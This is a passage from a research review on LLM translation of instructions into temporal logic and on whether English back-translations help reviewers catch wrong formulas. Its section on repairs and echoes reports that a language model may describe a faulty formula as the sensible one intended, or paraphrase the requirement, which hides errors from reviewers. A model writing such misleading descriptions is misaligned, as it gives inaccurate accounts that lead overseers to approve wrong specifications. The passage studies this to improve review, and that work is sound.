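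Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students who had studied Z for about two months. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about mathematical symbols, 79% of those about implications and 63% of those about operations that leave part of the state unspecified. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that modest training is enough for people to understand specifications, and that the findings of Vinter and colleagues do not necessarily hold.

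The two experiments differ much less in their results than in their conclusions, since one team stressed the errors and the other stressed the successes. The students got 83% of the simple implications right, while the trained readers in the earlier experiment averaged about 85%. The students' accuracy fell to 66% for nested implications, which are common in temporal formulas.

The students' trouble with unspecified state is also relevant to temporal logic. In most programming languages, a variable keeps its value until something changes it. In Z, an operation that doesn't mention a variable may leave it with any value. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs. Like Z, LTL doesn't constrain variables that a formula leaves out. A formula that never mentions the back door allows the robot to leave it open, and a reader who assumes that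 unmentioned things stay the same will not notice this.

Neither study measured affirmation bias directly. Siu and colleagues cite Vinter's work as an earlier instance of it, but Vinter and colleagues asked people to draw conclusions, not to approve or reject specifications. Vinter's team report no signs of "affirmative premiss bias" in the "if … then" experiment, though that term refers to reasoning more readily from positive statements than from negative ones. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer did ask their students whether specifications matched English descriptions, which is almost exactly a reviewer's task, but they report the students' preferences and times for those questions without saying how often the answers were right.

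### Does a different notation help?

Notation can affect how well people understand temporal properties, even though the capture-the-flag experiment found no format effect. Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, ran two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total. Each participant worked with one of three notations: LTL, a language for querying streams of events, or a set of named patterns for common temporal requirements. In both experiments, the patterns were significantly easier to understand than LTL or the query language, and the query language was easier than LTL.

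These findings are compatible. The English text in the experiment by Siu and colleagues replaced the formula's symbols but kept its structure, so readers still had to work out how the nested operators combined. With a named pattern, readers have less to work out.

Even when two formulas are equivalent and use the same notation, one can be harder to reason about than the other. Vinter and colleagues built a statistical model from their results and applied it to a rule that was in effect "if the missile is off target, the report is a miss". Given a report of a hit, the reader has to reason backwards to conclude that the missile is on target. The model predicted that an expert would succeed 95.6% of the time, and a novice who saw the same rule with meaningless letters about 60% of the time. When they rewrote the rule as "if the report is a hit, the missile is on target", the predicted success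 rates rose to 99.5% and 97.1%.

Those figures are predictions from a model that explained only 18% of the variation in the original answers. The predicted direction is still plausible and easy to apply. Candidate D from the kitchen example, G(¬d → ¬k), is equivalent to G(k → d). A reviewer who asks what happens on a wet floor can read the answer directly from the first formula but has to reason backwards from the second.

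### Newer evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the capture-the-flag experiment. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) comes closest to a rebuttal. It describes ASQ-IT, an interface for asking questions about a learning agent's behaviour in finite-trace LTL. Participants with no training in logic learned to express behaviour as queries and understand the output, and they improved over time, although some struggled with constraints and the syntax for relations between agents. This is good evidence that a well-designed interface can make temporal logic usable. But the participants were exploring queries with the tool's help, which is easier than finding the flaw in a plausible formula they did not write.

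Other recent work still relies on people's opinions of a specification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained graduate students rated how well machine-generated specifications for program code aided understanding and captured what the program was meant to do. The ratings did not differ significantly from those for the reference specifications. If the students were like the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, they could have sincerely given a wrong specification a high rating.

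The closest recent counterpart to the capture-the-flag result is a study of Python code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, short functions with English descriptions. Each function came with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated condition. The programmers judged whether each assertion described the function correctly.

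This task is much closer to reviewing a translation. The programmers knew the language, had no game to solve and could compare the assertion with both the description and the code. They still recognised only 49% of the incorrect assertions, compared with 74% of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Some cases included an English comment on the assertion, but accuracy was similar without one, at 62.7% overall.

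An assertion counted as incorrect in this study if it rejected at least one result that the description allowed. All the incorrect assertions were therefore too strict in some way, while the specifications that misled people in the capture-the-flag experiment were too permissive. People approved too much in both cases. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For the correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch. Kaufman and colleagues count this as an intuitive understanding of completeness, which seems generous.

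The accuracy figures give an estimate of what such a reviewer would add. Suppose a translator produces 1,000 formulas and gets 83% right, the single-attempt rate that Newcomb and Ochoa measured for GPT 5.2, and reviewers judge them as accurately as the programmers judged assertions. The reviewers would approve about 613 right formulas and 87 wrong ones, so 88% of the approved formulas would be right, up from 83%. They would reject 83 wrong formulas and 217 right ones. This estimate applies results for Python to temporal logic, which is very different, and reviewers might behave differently when errors are rarer than in the study. Even so, approval by one reader adds little assurance, and most of the rejected formulas would be right.

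The results also varied widely between functions. One function returns the sorted elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion fails when the first list contains a shared element twice, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised that it was wrong. For another function, which concerns matching parentheses, 82% spotted the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. A general tendency to approve assertions cannot explain the second result. People may have judged assertions partly by whether they looked like the description, which could lead them to reject a correct one.

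Kaufman and colleagues had not planned to study the gap between correct and incorrect assertions, so they followed it up by asking ten more developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, three of them incorrect. The assertions were for functions chosen mainly because the gap had been large. The developers got 39 of the 50 judgements right, or 78%. The published results for the same functions imply that the original participants would have got about 56% right on the same mix. Ten people are too few to show that thinking aloud caused the improvement, but slower reading may have played a part. In the main study, programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

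The developers who thought aloud judged an assertion incorrect 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through a specific example that broke it. In 14 of the 18, they had already begun to suspect a mistake for another reason.

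## What does translating a formula back into English show, and what does it hide?

A reviewer who misreads formulas may still be good at comparing two English sentences, and back-translation relies on this.

Some errors then become obvious. One requirement in *Feedback Makes Perfect* is that a projector's blackout blind must stay closed for the next five minutes. A small model translated it with F in place of G, and the back-translation read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". A reviewer would reject Candidate C from the kitchen example just as quickly, since "whenever the robot is in the kitchen, the floor is dry then or later" is clearly a different instruction. Missing parts of a requirement should also be fairly easy to spot. They were the most common kind of error Newcomb and Ochoa logged in their models' wrong formulas, accounting for 32 of 137.

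Other errors disappear in the English. Which ones disappear depends partly on how the software writes it.

### How software turns a formula into English

The most predictable method uses a program with fixed rules. The program parses the formula into a syntax tree, with an operator at each branching point and the propositions at the ends, and replaces each operator with a set phrase. The tool in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* works this way, and its benchmark formulas use only nine operators, so a person could check every phrase in a few minutes. If each phrase is right and readers can tell which words belong to which operator, the English is right for formulas of any length.

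The second condition is harder to meet. *Formal Specifications from Natural Language* (2022) notes that "Globally a holds and b holds" could mean either G(a ∧ b) or (G a) ∧ b. Its grammar therefore adds "it is the case that" after "Globally" whenever a complex formula follows. This phrase marks where the scope of G begins but doesn't, on its own, mark where it ends. "Globally it is the case that a holds and b holds and c holds" fits both G(a ∧ b ∧ c) and G(a ∧ b) ∧ c. Indentation or a numbered list would distinguish the two, but the result would no longer be an ordinary sentence.

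Rule-based English also becomes hard to read when operators are nested. The LTL tutor built by Prasad and colleagues first looks for common patterns that have their own templates, so G F α becomes "There will always be a point in the future where α (holds)". If no pattern matches, it translates one operator at a time, and F(n → G z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues call confusing and unnatural.

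Templates read better, but each one can introduce a mistake. The tutor's template for G(α → X(β U δ)) is "Whenever α (happens), β (will hold) until δ (holds)", which omits the X. The formula allows β to be false at the step when α happens, but most readers of the English would probably expect β to be true from that step. Prasad and colleagues avoided language models here because they wanted the English never to be wrong. Fixed rules guarantee that the same formula always gets the same English, but a mistaken rule still produces wrong English.

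In *Towards Explainable Formal Methods* (2022), Cherukuri, Ferrari and Spoletini trained a neural network instead, hoping for more flexible and readable sentences. They wrote English translations for 54 formulas, none with nested temporal operators, and made 12,192 examples from these by swapping letters. The test formulas therefore differed from the training formulas only in their letters. The network scored 93.53% on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. But for (c ∧ q) U o, it wrote that u, rather than o, must hold at some point, perhaps confusing the proposition with the operator, and that sentence still scored 94%. For (c U q) ∧ (o U q), it left out the second half.

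Current systems mostly prompt a general language model to translate formulas back into English. For STL, *SCP-NL2TL* prompts the model to keep every proposition symbol, give every time interval with its exact numbers, add or drop nothing, and write one plain English sentence. The output is usually fluent, even for nested formulas, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful, because the model may not follow the prompt.

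*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control* gives some idea of how much meaning a model can lose when it makes English more fluent. To build a benchmark, the researchers generated random formulas, translated them into English with fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results. They then inspected the paraphrases that none of the models under test could turn back into an equivalent formula. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the models' average translation accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Some of the formulas had up to nine levels of nested temporal operators, so everyday requirements should survive paraphrasing better than this. Some of the paraphrases they replaced may have been unclear rather than wrong, but unclear English is nearly as bad for a reviewer.

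### Faithful English can still be the wrong English

In *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models*, Guta and Kusper (2025) proposed having a language model write the formal specification, fixed rules translate it back into English, and whoever wrote the original text approve or reject the result. They chose fixed rules over a language model for the translation back into English because they wanted its output to be explainable. Their specifications are UML diagrams, which describe the structure and behaviour of software, so the proposal does not cover temporal logic directly.

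A prototype tested on the requirements for a web shop gave discouraging results. For the requirement "Validate stock on each cart update", the requirement's author sees a description of the cart that lists some of its nine fields, two functions and its links to other objects. One of the functions is called validateStock, so the author can confirm that a stock check exists, but not that it runs on each update. The requirement to recalculate totals has the same description, word for word. The text for a third requirement ends by praising the design as cohesive, which is out of place because the reader's job is to find faults.

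Guta and Kusper concluded that mechanical translation isn't enough even when the text is well worded, and that the tool isn't ready for practical use. They attributed this to a difference in the level of abstraction, since the original describes what the shop should do and the back-translation lists the shop's parts.

This is less of a problem in temporal logic because G and F correspond roughly to "always" and "eventually", but the propositions can still cause it. If a formula represents "the floor is dry" as thresholds on readings from three moisture sensors, a faithful back-translation will describe the sensors, and the person who mopped the floor may not know whether the thresholds are right.

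### One sentence for three formulas

A back-translation can be natural and fair to the formula but still useless for telling candidates apart, as the kitchen example shows. Candidate A is ¬k U d, where k means that the robot is in the kitchen and d means that the floor is dry. The obvious English translation is "stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry". This is also the obvious translation of candidate B, (¬k U d) ∨ G¬k, which is the weak until. It even fits candidate D, G(¬d → ¬k), if the reader takes the sentence as a standing rule.

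Yet no two of these formulas are equivalent. If the floor never dries and the robot never enters, only A is violated. If the floor dries but is wet again when the robot first enters, only D is violated. A reviewer could see the same back-translation for all three formulas, and because it matches the original instruction almost word for word, the reviewer would have good reason to approve whichever one produced it.

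Fixed rules do a little better with B because they preserve the "or", producing something like "the robot is out until the floor is dry, or the robot is always out". Cosler and colleagues use a sentence of this form, "a holds until b holds or always a holds", as an example of ambiguity that a person has to resolve, because the order of operations is unclear. Here the ambiguity is harmless because the two readings, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), are equivalent, and both express the weak until. However, the rules still translate A as a plain "until", so a reviewer who sees only A gets no hint that a stronger or weaker version exists.

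More literal English can separate the three.

| Candidate | Literal rendering | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | The floor is dry now or becomes dry at some later step. At every step before the first dry one, the robot is out of the kitchen. | 27 |
| B | The floor need not ever become dry. At every step before the first dry one, or at every step if none is dry, the robot is out of the kitchen. | 30 |
| D | The robot is never in the kitchen at a step when the floor is wet. | 15 |

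For A and B, the reviewer has to compare the original instruction, 10 words of everyday English, with a translation about three times as long that mentions steps and first dry steps. Cherukuri and colleagues used a similarly literal wording for U in their training data, beginning "There has to be a moment (the current one or in the future)". With the kitchen propositions filled in, their sentence is 43 words long. It is still slightly ambiguous, because it requires the left side to hold "from the current moment to that moment" without making clear whether the last moment counts.

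Even the literal rendering of A is easy to misread. "The floor is dry now or becomes dry at some later step" sounds like a prediction about the floor, when it is actually part of what the formula requires. A better option may be to keep the everyday sentence and add a consequence:

- **A:** Stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry. A run in which the floor never dries breaks this rule.
- **B:** Stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry. If the floor never dries, staying out forever is fine.

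These take 21 and 20 words, and the difference is now easy to see. Cherukuri and colleagues similarly added a note in brackets for G(a → b), saying that a does not need to hold for the formula to be true. However, someone has to know in advance which misreadings to warn about. The catalogue of errors with U, G and F is a reasonable place to start.

Literal translations also become harder to follow when operators are nested. When one until operator contains another, "before that step" could refer to either of two steps, so the writer has to name the steps. The English is then close to the operator's formal definition, which the reviewer wanted to avoid reading.

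### Wrong formulas that sound right

Words other than "until" also cause trouble. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permits manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. GPT 5-mini gave a typical wrong answer, G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), where a means that automatic selection is active and p that override is permitted. In English, this becomes "whenever automatic selection is active and neither special condition applies, override is permitted at the next step".

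That sounds right because people often hear "if" as "only if". A child who is told "you can have a biscuit if you've done your homework" understands that no homework means no biscuit. The formula, however, doesn't restrict what happens under e or h, so a system that permits override in both conditions satisfies it. Only 17% of the attempts at this requirement were correct, the lowest rate among the fifteen requirements, and Newcomb and Ochoa found that models often reversed the implication. An accurate back-translation would do little to help unless it added that override may also be permitted at other times.

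Two of the logged sessions in *Feedback Makes Perfect* end with the reviewer accepting a wrong formula after a plausible English description. The reviewer in both was a language model, so the sessions show what the English can hide but not how often people would miss it.

In the first example, hazard lights must start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses a switch or the car places an emergency call. After six rounds of correction, the translator produced (switch → F≤0.5 flash) ∧ (call → F≤0.5 flash). The back-translation stated that both rules must hold, and the simulated reviewer accepted it. But the printed formula lacks the outer G that earlier attempts included, so it applies only at the first instant. If the driver presses the switch a minute later, the formula doesn't require the lights to flash. This recurring omission is easy to miss in English because a rule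 sounds permanent even without the word "always".

In the second example, a drone must reach an altitude band within 40 seconds and stay there for the next five minutes. The first attempt, F≤40(band ∧ G≤300 band), was a reasonable translation, but the simulated reviewer rejected it. Seven rounds later, the reviewer accepted ¬band U≤40 (band ∧ G≤300 band), which was described in English as staying outside the band until the drone enters it and then remaining inside. The paper defines U so that the left side must still hold when the right side becomes true. The drone would therefore have to be outside and inside the band at the same moment, so no flight can satisfy the accepted formula. The formula would be satisfiable under the definition of until used for LTL, which requires the left side to hold only before that moment. The English word "until" fits both definitions. A satisfiability checker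 would have caught the error immediately, which is a good reason to run one before showing a reviewer any English.

Another check is a round trip, in which software translates the English back into a formula and tests whether the new formula is equivalent to the original. The search for faulty paraphrases described above used essentially this method, which is good at finding meaning that the English has lost. It does not detect an ambiguous phrase that the software translates the same way in both directions. If a model always translates "until" as U, the short English version of A will pass, although the reviewer may read the same sentence as B.

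### Repairs, echoes and repeated misreadings

A language model can also hide an error by writing English that doesn't match the formula. This can happen in three ways.

The model may silently repair a strange formula by describing a more sensible one. Given G(k → F d) with propositions called in_kitchen and floor_dry, it could easily write that the robot may enter only when the floor is dry. The reviewer would then approve C based on a sentence that describes a different requirement. The model can do this without seeing the original instruction, because the names alone suggest what somebody probably wanted.

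A prompt can forbid the model to repair a formula while translating it. In *SCP-NL2TL*, the prompt for a spatial logic instructs the model not to guess the user's intent and to put faithfulness ahead of fluency. Neutral names should also help. The STL and LTL formulas in that study use placeholders such as prop_1, which give the model little to guess from, and software could restore the real descriptions afterwards. Neither study measures whether these precautions change how often a model repairs a formula.

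A model that has seen the original sentence may paraphrase it instead of translating the formula. This could happen in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, where each model wrote a formula and, in the same answer, a short explanation matching phrases in the requirement to parts of the formula. Such an explanation is useful evidence of how the model interpreted the requirement, but weaker evidence of what the formula means, because a model can explain the requirement correctly and still write the wrong formula.

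Newcomb and Ochoa found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas, but they doubt that explanations alone are enough for non-experts and recommend adding a timeline diagram. They didn't score the explanations for accuracy or test them on readers. They also consulted the explanations when a formula's intent was unclear, which may have made their judgements slightly generous.

As a safeguard, *Feedback Makes Perfect* gives the back-translator only the formula, without the requirement or earlier attempts. A panel of three other models then compares the back-translator's English with the requirement. On 400 cases labelled by experts, the panel recognised 150 of 151 mismatches and 248 of 249 matches. The study didn't test a back-translator that could see the requirement, so the result doesn't show how much hiding it contributed. Judges that read the formula directly scored 92.8%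 and 94.4%, but they were single models rather than a panel and were tested on different cases.

Hiding the requirement doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes either. In one session the formula was correct from the first round, but the back-translator rendered "greater than" as "not equal to" ten times in a row. The simulated reviewer kept asking for a correction the formula didn't need, and the session ended without an accepted formula. A person who sees only the English would have the same problem.

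Translating a formula back into English can repeat the misreading that produced it. If a model misreads U as the weak until, it will write ¬k U d for B and then translate ¬k U d back as B. The English will look correct even though the formula is wrong. Hiding the original English from the model does not prevent this, because the model misreads U in both directions.

The results of *SCP-NL2TL* are consistent with this, although they have other explanations. GPT-5.2 wrote the STL formulas and translated them back into English, and another model scored how well the English matched the instruction. Given one right and one wrong formula, the score identified the wrong one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When GPT-5.2 had translated an instruction consistently, 37.5% of its formulas were still wrong, and the score identified the wrong formula slightly less often, 60% of the time.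 Some of the difficulty comes from the benchmark, in which 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas. The score reached 87% when GPT-5.2 back-translated another model's formulas, but those were in a spatial logic, so the improvement may not be due to using two models.

Fixed rules avoid all three problems because they translate the formula without using the original or guessing what the user wanted. In the tool from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control*, the user therefore approves only the rule-based English. A language model adds an explanation to make that text easier to understand, but the explanation has no formal role in the approval. Users may still confuse the two, especially when the explanation is more pleasant to read.

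No method of back-translation checks whether the software defines each proposition the way its English description does. If the English description of k is "the robot enters the kitchen" but the software sets k to true whenever the robot is in the kitchen, the back-translation will match the instruction and hide the mistake. Badly formulated propositions were the second most common error that Newcomb and Ochoa logged, with 29 cases. To catch them, a reviewer needs to see both the English and the condition under which the software sets each proposition to true.

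## Do English explanations make reviewers more accurate, or only more confident?

An English explanation is useful if it helps reviewers reject more wrong formulas without rejecting more right ones. Researchers often measure something easier, such as whether people like an explanation or feel more confident after reading it, but a reviewer can do both and still approve a wrong formula.

### Classroom studies with temporal logic

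Two studies have looked at how students use generated explanations of LTL formulas. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students learn LTL and then interpret a series of formulas, with and without descriptions written by a language model. The researchers then improved their prompt and evaluated the quality of its explanations. Comparing students' interpretations with and without descriptions is the right approach, but the abstract gives no sample size or accuracy figures and doesn't mention what happened when a description was wrong. It also doesn't mention a second group of students for the improved prompt.

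*Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL* (Kung, Punuru et al., 2026) examines how students interact with a model's explanations while translating LTL formulas into English. Its data package covers a pilot study, a classroom study and a tool called LTL-Parr-tner. The abstract published with the package gives no results.

Even a large improvement in these classrooms would only partly answer the question. The students had to work out what a formula means, and a student can do that without reading the formula by rewording the model's description, as long as the description is right. A reviewer also needs to notice when the description is wrong, and a higher average score would not show whether students could do that.

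The remaining evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging exam answers, Python assertions and database queries. It does not involve temporal logic unless stated otherwise.

### Liking an explanation

In the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, participants tended to prefer the English version of an STL specification, but it did not make their judgments more accurate. Studies of generated explanations also give reasons to distrust ratings.

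In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of logic programs, which are sets of logical rules. Their system, LENS, learned a program that finds a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. Language models then explained the program in plain English.

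Three language models scored LENS's explanations above handwritten templates on two older problems. Ai and colleagues then ran a trial on the circuit problem and analysed the results of 144 people: 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations from LENS, and 42 read concise explanations by experts instead. Everyone then chose tests for 15 problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem.

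This shows that a high score from a language model judge is weak evidence of an explanation's quality. When the researchers checked the top-scoring explanations for one of the tasks, they found some that ignored the circuit's structure, which they considered a critical error. The result doesn't show that people liked explanations that failed to help them, because all three judges were language models, and two of them had also written explanations.

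Among the 56 participants who did well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than either of the other groups. Ai and colleagues suggest that the generated explanations were so thorough that they overwhelmed readers. If so, the long literal back-translations that distinguish one "until" from another may also overwhelm reviewers. But this was an exploratory analysis of a subgroup, and the participants had to apply what they had learned to new problems, whereas a reviewer can keep the explanation open while judging the formula.

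### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured liking and accuracy in the same people. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with a language model's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

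One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. The table gives percentages, and the difference column is the percentage of right answers accepted minus the percentage of wrong answers accepted.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Explanations rated helpful |
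|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | – |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 72.4 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 64.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 56.5 |

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful more often than any other explanation, and those who read it also accepted the most wrong answers. They rated the full reasoning helpful least often, although it separated right answers from wrong ones as well as anything else did. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time.

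Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments, for and against an answer, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their own figures every type of explanation helped, and the full reasoning helped as much as the two-sided arguments. People shown the two-sided arguments did accept wrong answers least often, at a rate seven percentage points below that of the group with no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

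The paper also states that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which it defines as the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong. But in its results, false trust was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lower with the one-sided argument (43.9%). The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and of right answers by about 14, so a smaller share of the accepted answers were wrong.

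False trust also depends heavily on how often the machine is right. The group with the one-sided argument accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, and the machine was right half the time. If the machine had been right 83% of the time and the group had accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would have fallen from 44% to 14%. Studies of formula review would do better to report the percentage of wrong formulas that reviewers approve, alongside the percentage of right ones.

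### Explanations of database queries

Database researchers have faced a similar problem for longer. Software that turns English questions into formal queries can produce a valid query that answers a different question from the one asked.

*Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) reports the most encouraging result. Crowd workers saw candidate queries explained in English, with highlights in the table, and judged 78.4% of the explanations correctly. Non-experts who saw only the formal queries could not identify the right ones. Explanations clearly help people who can't read the notation at all.

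This supports back-translation less strongly than it appears to. The highlights may explain much of the result, since they pointed readers to the data itself. The 78.4% is also hard to interpret because the software offered up to seven candidates per question. If the figure counts each candidate separately, someone who rejected all seven when one was right would score 86%.

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to help people find and repair wrong queries: diagrams, a conversation with a chatbot, and step-by-step English explanations with examples. In their study of 26 participants, all three had only limited effects on speed and accuracy.

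The difference may come from the kinds of errors tested. Ning and colleagues used mistakes made by the best systems of the time, and they note that earlier researchers had mostly evaluated such tools on simple mistakes. As temporal logic translators improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, such as writing F for G, and more of the remaining errors may sound right in English. An explanation that helped reviewers with an older model may therefore help less with a newer one.

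### Feeling sure

Kaufman and colleagues' study of Python assertions comes closest to deliberately giving reviewers false descriptions. Programmers saw each assertion with either no comment or one of four kinds of English comment. An exact comment matched the assertion, an under-specified comment left out a constraint, an over-specified comment added one, and the fourth kind did both. A language model wrote the comments, and the researchers checked which kind each one was.

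Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy. Programmers spent an average of 115 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment and 94 seconds on one with no comment, so they apparently read the comments but got little from them.

Programmers were least accurate when they saw under-specified comments. They were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). The difference in confidence was statistically significant. The drop in accuracy was significant only in comparison with exact comments, and Kaufman and colleagues describe the accuracy comparison with no comment as anecdotal. They also didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so the effect on accuracy needs replication.

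The finding matters for back-translation because a short English sentence can easily leave something out, as the everyday wording of candidate A does. An omission may be harder to notice than a contradiction because nothing conflicts with what the reader wants. The paper reports no similar drop for comments that both added and left out constraints, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't establish it.

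These programmers could check every comment against the assertion beside it. Someone who can't read LTL has no way to do this, so a misleading description could do more harm.

*Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) studied trust by asking students how much they relied on ChatGPT when writing specifications in the B-method, a formal notation for software. Students counted as trusting ChatGPT if they attributed at least some of their performance to its help. The researchers also measured how closely each student's specification resembled ChatGPT's output. They concluded that the students did not trust it blindly, and that lower trust was associated with better results.

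That correlation may mean that stronger students needed less help. Both measures also reflect how much students used ChatGPT more than whether they trusted it too much. For example, a student who copies a correct specification has relied heavily on ChatGPT without making a mistake.

### Slowing the reviewer down

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call such measures "cognitive forcing functions" and argue that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Palod and colleagues object that it is hard to isolate the effect of an explanation in studies of this kind, because participants who can solve the problem themselves don't need one.

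Their own experiment required participants to write down their answer to a problem before seeing the model's, but only if they said they knew it. With no explanation, the participants who did this judged 80% of the model's answers correctly, but their knowledge could account for the whole result.

A reviewer who can't read LTL could still state what they intended before seeing any formula or back-translation. The person who gave the kitchen instruction could answer two questions: is it acceptable for the robot to stay out forever if the floor never dries, and may the robot go back in if the floor gets wet again? Someone who answers "no" to the second question has a reason to reject candidate B. However, the answer helps only if the description is detailed enough to reveal the conflict, and B's everyday wording isn't.

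A language model could also easily argue both for and against a formula. For candidate A, the argument against might be that a robot waiting forever beside a leaking pipe would break the rule. The evidence from exam problems is thin and mixed. Participants who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with no explanation. Those who said they already knew the answer judged 61.5% correctly with two-sided arguments and 80.0% with no explanation. These subgroups may be very small, but a weak objection could plausibly lead a knowledgeable reviewer to abandon a correct judgement.

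A more conventional approach is to ask a specific question about each part of a specification. In *AuXSpec* (2026), reviewers used such a rubric to check 300 formal specifications of programs against their English descriptions. They found 12 of the 14 known errors. For nine of these, a theorem about the specification had already been proved from the wrong statement, so the proof had not revealed the error. One of the 14 was a precedence mistake that made a specification reject every possible output, although the text seemed correct.

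This detection rate is much higher than the programmers achieved with Python assertions, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 14 errors include only those that review or an attempted proof uncovered, so errors that both missed aren't counted. Also, no group reviewed the same specifications without the rubric.

### How to measure over-trust

No published study appears to have measured how much reviewers over-trust English back-translations of temporal logic formulas by deliberately including fluent but false ones. The model-written descriptions in the classroom study by Halili and colleagues may have contained mistakes, but accidental mistakes are hard to compare with correct descriptions of the same formulas.

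A suitable experiment would show reviewers an instruction and a formula, sometimes with a description, and ask whether the formula matches the instruction. For example, the instruction could be "The robot may be in the kitchen only when the floor is dry", with k and d defined as before. Each reviewer would see one of the six combinations below.

| Description | With the right formula, G(k → d) | With the wrong formula, G(k → F d) |
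|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Faithful | Whenever the robot is in the kitchen, the floor is dry. | Whenever the robot is in the kitchen, the floor is dry then or later. |
| False | Whenever the robot is in the kitchen, the floor is dry then or later. | Whenever the robot is in the kitchen, the floor is dry. |

The most important case pairs the wrong formula with a false description that matches the instruction perfectly. If reviewers approve the wrong formula more often with this description than with none, the increase measures over-trust. The right formula with a false description is a useful control, because a general tendency to approve would raise approval in all six cases, while a reviewer who relies only on the English would reject the right formula here.

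Reviewers need to see the formula and a key to its symbols in every case. If they see only a false description that matches the instruction, approving the formula is reasonable, and the tool is at fault. They also need enough training to find some errors without a description, or comparing reviews with and without one will reveal little.

An experiment on over-trust should use cases where the right verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three people independently reviewed machine-written mathematical statements in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases. Two reviewers rejected one statement because it left a property implicit in a definition, while the third accepted it. The experiment's instructions should therefore have only one reasonable reading, and each wrong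 formula should have a specific trace that demonstrates the error.

The results would also show when descriptions are worth providing. Suppose reviewers approve 50% of wrong formulas with no description, 30% with a faithful one and 80% with a false one. For every 100 wrong formulas described, faithful descriptions would prevent 20 mistaken approvals and false ones would cause 30 more. Providing descriptions would therefore reduce mistaken approvals as long as fewer than 40% of the wrong formulas came with a false one. False descriptions may be more common for wrong formulas than for formulas overall, if models tend to describe strange formulas as more sensible than they are. A full comparison would also count the correct formulas that reviewers reject.

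The experiment would need about 170 independent judgements per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistaken approvals from 50% to 65%, and more if each person contributes several. Reviewers should rate their confidence and the description's helpfulness separately from their verdict. Some could answer questions about the instruction before seeing the formula, to test whether committing to answers first reduces over-trust.

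It would also be worth testing reviewers with the formula hidden, since many will rely on the English anyway. In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) hid the requirement from the back-translating model, as *Feedback Makes Perfect* does. A second model then compared the English with the requirement. Showing this second model the formal specification as well lowered its score by 1.4 to 4.5 points. People may respond differently, but seeing the formula does not necessarily help.

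Finally, a study should make false descriptions rare for at least some reviewers. Half of the answers in the exam study were wrong, which could have kept people suspicious. A reviewer who has read 40 accurate descriptions in a row may be much less suspicious of the forty-first, and that is closer to how people would use a good translator.

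## Does checking and editing a formula piece by piece make review easier?

A reviewer who works with sub-translations, the pairs of sentence fragment and formula part, can correct a bad pair without rewriting the rest. For candidate A in the kitchen example, ¬k U d, the pairs might be:

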